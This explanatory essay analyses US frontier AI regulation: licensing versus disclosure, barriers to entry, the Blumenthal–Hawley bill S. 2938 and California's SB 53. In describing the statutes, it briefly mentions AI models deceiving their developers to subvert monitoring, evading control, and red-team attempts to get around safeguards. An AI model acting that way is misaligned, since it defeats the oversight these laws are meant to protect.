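# Licensing or disclosure for frontier AI: how the rules work and which of them keep new developers out

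## What a licence, an approval and a disclosure duty each require

Frontier AI regulation is the body of proposed and existing law that applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Broadly, a government can either forbid a company to build or release such a model without official permission, or let the company proceed but require it to publish or report what it knows about the model's dangers. The American debate over this choice intensified in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Governments can also order a halt to a model already on sale, or require official approval of a particular model, which Guha and colleagues treat as a type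 of licensing.

A hypothetical company, Calder, illustrates the differences. It has sixty employees and one large model, which it plans to start selling on 1 March. Calder is an entrant, a company trying to enter a market where others, the incumbents, already sell frontier models.

Calder's model falls under the rules because training it took 2 × 10^26 computing operations, and most of the American texts set the threshold at 10^26. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. Officials can count operations in the same way for every developer, but they cannot yet measure danger that consistently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, defines frontier models by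 their potential for severe harm and offers computing power only as a first way to find them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this measure will work for long, because better algorithms give smaller models the same abilities. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends a threshold for a different reason, which is that it marks where the government's knowledge runs out, whether or not the danger begins there. Most important for Calder, the count ignores revenue and headcount, so the rules put its sixty people in the same class as the largest laboratories, while a rival that stays below the threshold has no duties under them.

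### One release under six rules

Under a **registration** rule, Calder files a form before 1 March and may then sell without waiting for a reply. Hadfield's version of the form covers the computing power and data used to make the model, the data's sources, the number of parameters (the adjustable values set during training), the tests Calder ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. Officials keep the answers confidential. Calder must answer fully and honestly but need not prove that the model is safe, and officials can refuse little except an incomplete form. Hadfield would also penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on the register, so Calder would struggle to find business customers if it didn't register.

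A **disclosure** rule does not delay the release either. Calder can publish its safety policy and test results and sell the model the same day. It does not apply for permission, so officials have no application to refuse. If they later suspect that the published results are false, they must prove it, and Calder then risks a fine while the model stays on sale. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which mainly informs the public, from registration, which mainly informs the government. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law.

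With an **outside audit**, Calder must give an independent firm access to its records and model, and the firm judges them against a standard and reports what it finds. Whether Calder can keep its 1 March date depends on the report's legal effect. If the law only requires an audit every year, as it does for listed companies' accounts, Calder can sell first, and a bad report leads to repairs or a fine. If the law forbids sale until the auditor signs, a private firm, probably one that Calder pays, has the power of a licensing office. The auditor also needs something definite to check. Guha and colleagues report that New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring software after receiving many comments and requests to clarify what the audits required.

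Under a **stop order** system, Calder can start selling on 1 March without permission, and officials who think the model dangerous must find grounds for halting it and be ready to defend them. If they succeed, Calder must withdraw or restrict the model. Anderljung and colleagues point to a precedent in company law: American securities regulators can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company, although nobody needs a licence to become one. A stop order can come too late if people have already copied the model's weights (its trained parameters). In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMa model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If Calder releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, copies already downloaded would stay in circulation even if a stop order in April punished Calder.

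Under **pre-approval**, Calder no longer controls the release date. It must submit evidence that this particular model meets a standard and wait for a decision. Calder bears the burden of proof. If the regulator refuses, the model stays off the market until Calder changes it and applies again, or wins an appeal. American vaccine makers work under such a rule. They send the Food and Drug Administration their studies and draft labelling, and cannot sell a vaccine until the agency has finished its review. AI developers revise their products far more often, and Guha and colleagues ask which revisions would be big enough to need a fresh application. If repairing a fault needed one, the company would have to wait for approval before releasing the fix.

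Under **licensing of the developer**, the authority assesses Calder itself rather than its model. Guha and colleagues define a licence as authorisation to do something "otherwise legally prohibited". Calder must show that it is fit to hold one, for instance by proving that it can protect its models from theft and that it assesses risks before each training run. It may not sell its model until it has the licence, and a refusal shuts it out of the frontier model business entirely. If the licence covers development as well as release, Calder needs it before training the model, and so must apply with no product to show. Once licensed, Calder can release one model after another without asking again, but if the authority withdraws the licence, all of them must come off the market. The plan that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 would have licensed companies in this way.

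### When the authority does not answer

Suppose that on 1 March the authority has three examiners and forty files, and nobody has opened the file on Calder's model. Under a disclosure rule, the model is on sale that morning, whereas under pre-approval it may still be waiting in June. The only difference is whether a model can be sold before the authority has reviewed it. When there are too few examiners, a disclosure rule therefore allows the sale of models that nobody in government has looked at, while pre-approval creates a queue.

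The burden of proof also decides cases where the evidence is inconclusive, which may be common with frontier models. Guha and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify a property like catastrophic risk. If the evidence on Calder's model is inconclusive, whoever carries the burden loses. A stop order puts the burden on the authority, so the model stays on the market, whereas pre-approval puts it on Calder, which then can't release the model.

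The choice of default depends on which mistake a government would rather make. Anderljung and colleagues observe that penalties come after the fact, when a dangerous model may already have caused harm or spread too widely to be recalled. They still reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval rules for frontier AI deserve serious consideration, but that several preparatory steps should come first. The OECD's *Best practice principles for licensing and permitting*, however, warns from experience in older industries that governments too often require permits whenever they are uncertain, even for low-risk activities, and that the added procedures slow innovation and raise costs.

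Lawmakers can also keep the permit but change what happens when the regulator doesn't decide in time. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent*, guidance from an English local authority, treats an application as approved if the council fails to process it within the stated time, unless it could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. An AI approval law could set a similar deadline, and Calder would then know the longest it might have to wait for permission to sell. But lawmakers are considering rules for frontier models because the models could affect public safety, and Knowsley makes applicants wait for a decision in such cases. Some legal systems instead treat silence as a refusal, which at least gives the applicant a decision to challenge in court.

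### Why the labels mislead

Real laws mix these rules, and a law's title often doesn't show which ones it contains. The American Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after a detailed weighing of costs and benefits, so the registration is in effect a licence. Hadfield counts pesticides among the precedents for an AI register, although the register she proposes has no test to pass. Officials could still use her register to halt sales quickly, because buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid and officials could suspend it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Under her scheme, Calder would file a form in February and could receive what amounts to a stop order in May.

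Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure duty can also work as a licensing scheme or even a ban if the reports cost so much to prepare that few organisations can afford to comply. A law with "transparency" in its title might therefore still keep Calder out.

According to the Hoover Institution, an American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Calder could therefore legally decline and sell on 1 March, but it might not dare to. If companies wait for official consent that no law requires, the practice is de facto licensing, and the wording of the order is not evidence of whether they wait.

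### What counts as a barrier to entry

Loosely, a barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that burdens entrants more than incumbents. Economists have never agreed on the exact wording. George Stigler defined it narrowly, as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry and that the firms already in it do not bear. Joe Bain, writing earlier, looked at how far established sellers can keep prices above the competitive level, year after year, without attracting new firms. On Bain's approach, a high start-up cost can be a barrier even if every firm has paid it.

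The choice between Bain's and Stigler's definitions of a barrier to entry has decided lawsuits. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, describe a 1984 telephone case in which an American court followed Bain and counted the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition to health insurance and found no barrier.

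Now suppose that pre-approval requires an $80 million battery of tests, and that every developer pays for it, incumbents included. By Stigler's definition there is no barrier, since Calder and its rivals bear the same cost. But a model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee 2004) shows how such a cost can still limit entry. Demand follows the line Q = 1 − P, serving one more customer costs nothing, and each firm chooses its output given what the others sell. When N entrants join one incumbent, each firm earns 1/(N + 2)² before subtracting its cost of entry, so N entrants will come in only if that cost is less than 1/(N + 2)².

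In an example with invented figures, a monopolist would earn $1 billion. Each firm would earn $444 million if one entrant joined the incumbent, $250 million if two did and $160 million if three did. With a start-up cost of $200 million, the market has room for two entrants. If the tests raise that cost to $280 million, it has room for only one, and the price rises by a third. The incumbent paid for the tests too, but the number of rivals depends only on what an entrant must spend. The tests are therefore a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, but not under Stigler's, which counts only costs that the incumbent did not bear. If the law had exempted models already on sale, the tests would be a barrier under both definitions.

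The broader test seems more useful for judging AI rules, because the practical question is whether new developers enter and put competitive pressure on existing ones. McAfee and Mialon propose the term "antitrust" barrier for a cost that delays entry, whether or not incumbents once bore it too. A long official review could fit that description even if it is equally long for everyone. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short companion to the work of Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, and notes that many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing.

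### Capture, rivals' costs and the ladder

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Bribery can cause this, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Officials who know less than the industry turn to it for advice, and the advisers have their own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies hold most of the information, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

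A company can raise its rivals' costs with or without a captured regulator. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require such losses, and it can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. The dominant firm can profit even when its own costs rise, provided the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more. An incumbent that already runs a certain safety test would therefore lose little, and might gain, from a law that made Calder run it too.

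Critics accuse OpenAI of pulling up the ladder, meaning that it reached the frontier without needing a licence and then supported requiring one for later companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, supplies the economic reasoning: established developers can absorb the cost of pre-release compliance much more easily than startups can.

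## The Blumenthal–Hawley plan, from a licensing agency to a conditional ban on release

In September 2023, some months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a one-page plan for it. Two years later they introduced a bill that would instead forbid developers to release a frontier model unless they participate in a government testing programme and hand over the material that officials request. The bill creates no licence, but whether it still amounts to licensing depends largely on the meaning of "participate", which it does not define.

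### The one-page framework of 2023

Licensing is the first of five headings in the framework from Senator Blumenthal's office. An independent oversight body would run the scheme, and companies would have to register with it if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category would include developers far from the frontier. For example, a ten-person firm that sells face-matching software to the police would have to register, however little computing power its model took to train.

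To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and adverse incident reporting. The page lists these programmes but does not describe them. All four concern how the company works. Calder, the hypothetical developer with sixty employees, would have to show that it tests its models before release, but the page sets no minimum score for them. If the oversight body later added one, the licence would come close to pre-approval.

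The body could also audit companies "seeking licenses". Read literally, that covers only applicants, so a statute would have to extend the power to companies that already hold a licence. Otherwise the body could audit Calder when it applied, but not rivals that already had licences. The framework also asks Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules, and to let people sue AI companies whose models harm them.

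The framework addresses regulatory capture in one sentence, which would put the oversight body's staff under strong conflict-of-interest rules. The rules are also meant to prevent the "revolving door", in which officials take jobs at the companies they have regulated and industry staff become regulators. Such rules can stop an official from holding shares in OpenAI, but they do less about officials' dependence on the industry for information. Two proposals under the framework's transparency heading would probably help more with that. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents, so that outsiders could check what companies had told the regulator.

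The page leaves out most of what would decide Calder's chances. It does not define a "sophisticated" model by computing power or any other measure. It sets no deadline for the body to answer an application, lists no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a licence, and provides no appeal. Calder also could not tell whether it needed the licence before training its model or only before selling it, or whether models already on sale would need one. A statement of principles doesn't have to settle these details, but without them the framework allows very different kinds of licence. One that arrives within thirty days, with refusals only on listed grounds, would be a modest obstacle, while one with no deadline and no listed grounds could keep a new company out for good.

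### What the 2025 bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The plan no longer covers high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and it probably no longer covers GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

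The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law. If better algorithms produced a dangerous model with half the computing power, the department could not bring it under the rules on its own authority. The same clause protects smaller developers, because officials cannot lower the threshold to cover them without Congress.

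Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up an evaluation programme. The programme would offer developers standardised, classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get around a model's safeguards, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. The tests would estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this to include loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and a model's deception of its designers or operators. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The department would therefore have to collect data on whether AI damages competition, but nothing in the bill protects small competitors from its requirements.

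Section 4 requires developers to participate in the programme and to provide, on request, the material the department needs to carry it out. That may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and details of how the developer built and trained it. The next clause forbids anyone to deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Anyone who violates either requirement or the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit.

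S. 2938 keeps licensing only as a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing requirements, and update it at least once a year. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not separately repeal the ban, but a court would presumably hold that nobody can be required to take part in a programme that no longer exists.

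S. 2938 lacks several safeguards from the 2023 plan. It has no independent body, conflict-of-interest rules or public database, and it does not require companies to report incidents. It defines adverse incidents in detail, but only so that the department can test how likely they are.

### Is a conditional ban a licence?

The ban depends only on the two duties, and neither requires a particular test result. Suppose the Energy Department examines Calder's model in February and finds that it gives real help to someone building a weapon. The department must give Calder a formal report identifying the risk and may recommend ways to contain it. But Calder has taken part and supplied everything officials asked for, so it can lawfully start selling on 1 March, and officials would need some other law to stop it.

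The bill does not provide for any clearance, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a fine for every day that a tool operates without "government clearance". Senator Hawley's office described the bill more accurately in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which said that developers would have to submit product information to the department before deploying.

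S. 2938 makes release unlawful by default, as a licensing law would, but the developer can lift the prohibition by its own actions, without an official's approval. On paper, this is a compulsory disclosure rule that applies before release. It resembles the register that Hadfield proposes, where officials can refuse little except an incomplete form, but S. 2938 lets officials keep adding questions, while Hadfield lists in advance what the form must contain.

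An official who wanted to hold up Calder's model could use that power. The bill's list of materials is open-ended, and the only limit is that a request must be necessary to carry out the programme. The bill doesn't cap the number of requests or set a deadline for answering them. If the official asks Calder on 26 February for the full training data and the records of every training run, Calder fails to comply until it has sent them, and selling from 1 March would cost it at least $1 million a day. Calder could argue in court that the request was unnecessary, but if it kept selling meanwhile and lost after three months, it would owe at least $90 million, so a small company would probably wait to sell.

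It is less clear whether officials could block a release merely by doing nothing, because that depends on what "participate" means. It may mean only that Calder must enrol and make its model available, in which case Calder could start selling the model before the department had opened its file. But it may also mean completing the tests, and the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish them. Calder would then have to wait for the department, as it would under pre-approval. The text gives some support to the narrower reading, since the department must "offer" testing, and a company can decline an offer. But a developer that enrolled and then declined every test would defeat the purpose of the bill.

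Calder would also have no official document to show that it had complied. Its lawyers, worried about a daily fine, would want a letter from the department before the launch, and its investors and customers might too. If the department wrote such letters at its own pace, the result would be de facto licensing. Congress could prevent most of this with a short amendment, for example by limiting officials to one round of requests and treating a developer as compliant thirty days after it answered. Without such an amendment, a determined official or an understaffed office could turn S. 2938 from a disclosure law into something close to a licensing law.

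### Three developers under the bill

**A large laboratory** could manage most of the duties because it has lawyers, security staff and a testing team, and can spread their cost over many customers. A laboratory with a hypothetical revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of that. For a start-up with revenue of $20 million a year, the same fine would be about eighteen times its daily revenue. Courts could fine the laboratory more than the minimum, but they could not lower the fine to suit the start-up's size.

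The laboratory's main worry would probably be its weights, which let anyone who has them run the model. S. 2938 requires the laboratory to hand them over on request and contains no rules on how the department must store them or who is responsible if they leak. The bill also seems to cover models already on sale, because to deploy a system means to release it, sell it or "otherwise provide access" to it. Incumbents therefore do not get the exemption that would make the rules a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition. The rules could still be a barrier under Bain's broader approach, because an entrant has to meet the cost before it has any sales.

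**A start-up that modifies someone else's model** may find the bill hardest to comply with. For example, a start-up might spend a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to draft radiology reports. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, however little computing the modification takes, but it does not define the phrase. If the start-up is covered, officials may ask for the model's training data and original code, which the start-up lacks because the first developer never published them. The bill makes no exception for information a company does not hold, although a sensible official would not insist on it. A start-up that trained its own model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations to the department.

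**A publisher of open weights** has to comply before uploading its model, because the bill expressly counts open release as deployment. Requests for training data or code it wants to keep private are a greater concern for the publisher than handing over the weights, which it is about to publish. The bill does not prohibit open release or make it harder than a sale, even though nobody can recall the copies. If the department found a serious danger in the model a week before release, the publisher could still post it.

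It isn't clear whether the daily fine for an unlawful release would apply only to the day of the upload or to every day the file remained available. A hosting company that served the model unchanged would probably fall outside the bill, since only a developer can "deploy" a system and the company has not built, bought or altered it. Users who substantially altered the model and offered it to others would become covered developers. For a popular model, that could mean hundreds of small firms and hobbyists, and the bill has no exemption for size, revenue or non-commercial work.

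### Supporters and critics

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) makes the fullest argument for the bill. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The paper reads S. 2938 as a requirement to disclose before deployment, and supports it because the government would learn what the most capable models can do and become better at testing them. Congress would also receive a detailed plan within a year, and the bill would set a precedent for placing some burden on AI development when necessary, even a small one. The bill sets no pass mark, but this matters less to a supporter who expects stricter law to follow.

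MIRI also criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses one internally. The text is ambiguous about training. The duties in section 4 apply to every covered developer, whether or not it releases anything, and the definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run. But a covered system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, which suggests a finished model, and officials cannot request information about a project they do not know about. The criticism seems right about internal use, because the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody. A laboratory could use a model for its own research for months without breaching it.

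Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, and that lawmakers should combine it with reports of adverse events. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* observes that the department's annual updates to Congress only partly meet the need for such reports. The bill's omission of incident reporting is odd, since Blumenthal and Hawley made it a condition of the licence in 2023. Some faults appear only after millions of people have used a model, and the department would have no regular way to learn of them.

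Opponents fear that the bill would lead to further regulation. *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a commentary from Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog on security regulation, acknowledges that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers. But it calls the combination of compulsory information and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. This prediction has some support in the bill, which orders the department to recommend licensing requirements and other permanent rules, but Congress would have to pass a second law before any of them took effect.

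The bill also provides no new money. The department would have 90 days to set up classified testing of the world's most capable models, presumably with staff and funds from other work. This lack of funding matters more for entrants than the fear of later regulation does. If "participate" means finishing the tests, an office without a budget would cause the kind of delays that a start-up is least able to withstand.

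### The Blackburn draft and the state of the bill in late 2026

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined S. 2938 as a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, might be enough to win it a hearing there, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

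Blackburn also included the plan in her own much longer draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. Title VI repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, with the same threshold, duties, ban, minimum fine and seven-year limit. The rest of the draft covers chatbots, children's safety online, copyright, job losses and many other subjects, so a senator who liked the evaluation programme would also have to accept the draft's positions on all of those.

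Other parts of the draft address problems that Title VI does not. The draft's general definitions describe a "covered entity" by thresholds such as annual revenue above $500 million, which could have exempted small firms, but Title VI has its own definition of a developer, which does not depend on revenue. The title on liability defines a "substantial modification" as a deliberate change that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function or design. That definition would spare many start-ups that adapt a model in ways its maker intended, but it does not apply to Title VI, which leaves the phrase undefined.

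*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes a supporter who praised the draft for strengthening the Energy Department's ability to test advanced systems for strategic risks. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a disaster*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agrees that the government needs to evaluate frontier models but objects to a second programme for doing so. The draft gives a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but also requires the Energy Department to build a separate one in 90 days, without extra funds. A company like Calder could have to answer questions from both about the same model.

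In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blumenthal and Blackburn were the only cosponsors. In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They cited recent attacks by AI agents on public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

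The leaders did not take up the request. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November election, and Solender reports that President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Industry opposition no longer fully explained the inaction. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just called for the industry to slow down, though neither call was an endorsement of this bill. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate negotiations had stalled too.

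S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. By December 2026, attention had moved to newer bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI, not including S. 2938. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model's release, a return to the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 but left out of their bill.

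## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 lets developers release models without prior approval but requires them to publish certain documents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety plans they have published.

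### Who must publish what

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Summaries often blur the two classes. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, describes SB 53 as a law for large AI developers, although it covers smaller ones too.

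| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
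| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Calder is in the first class. Its report must give seven items, which are its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Calder doesn't have to test for dangers or report on them. It could probably copy most of the answers from its product page. If a larger company bought control of Calder, the buyer's revenue would count, and Calder could take on all the duties in the last column.

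Those duties centre on catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. S. 2938 would also have federal officials study damage to labour markets and civil liberties, which SB 53 leaves out.

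A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, the safeguards it applies to models that cross them, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

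SB 53 is also more lenient than S. 2938 towards companies that adapt other people's models. On the most natural reading, a start-up that adapts an open-weight model to draft radiology reports has no duties under SB 53. The computing power behind the original training run counts towards the threshold, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up itself has used far less than the threshold.

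### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers send their incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
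- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without injury or damage, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

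The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, although the United States Studies Centre describes incidents as going to the authorities and then to the public. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the details. A customer of Calder's would therefore not learn from the state that Calder's model had been involved in an incident.

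The act gives strong protection to the whistleblowers it covers. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But the act covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), referred to employees without this restriction. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way.

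If a product engineer at a large laboratory notices that a model about to go on sale gives dangerous answers about nerve agents, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for disclosing it, because assessing risk isn't the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects employees who report violations of the law. But releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal, so the engineer could have no violation to report.

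The sources also disagree about the maximum fine. The United States Studies Centre gives it as $10 million for repeated violations, but the enacted text caps it at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, with no higher tier for repeat offenders. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if a company broke the same promise every day for a month, the state could argue for thirty violations and the company for one. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

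SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. Calder must publish its report and disclose incidents, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. Ignoring the law would still be unwise, because California's unfair competition statute lets the attorney general sue over business practices that break other laws.

### What a developer can be punished for

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't require permission to train or release a model, set a level of safety that a model must reach, or give any official the power to halt a release. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) observed that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and called the approach "very light-touch".

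SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the label "transparency-only", which people often give the law for these reasons, is slightly wrong. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty clause separately covers a company that fails to comply with its own. The state can therefore enforce a standard that no official chose. For example, if a laboratory promises not to release a model above a certain danger level until outside experts have tested its safeguards, and then releases one without the tests, it has broken the law, even if it announces the omission on its website.

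This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to catch breaking its word than one that names a test and a pass mark, and SB 53 sets no minimum for how demanding a framework must be. A company can also weaken its framework later without anyone's consent, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly walking back their commitments, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

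The fine is also small, less than half an hour's revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion a year. A public finding that the lab had broken its own safety promises would probably cost it more, through lost customers or private lawsuits.

Enforcement also requires someone to discover the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030 and let the attorney general update the act's definitions, but the legislature removed both provisions. The state's Department of Technology can now recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

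### The first year

Large developers post their frameworks on their own websites, and the state doesn't have to keep a list, so it is hard to tell how many have complied. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework written for the act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the law, and the legislature noted that the major developers were publishing such documents voluntarily. In August 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

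The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself, whereas an official or court interpreting a regulator's standard would look to what the regulator meant.

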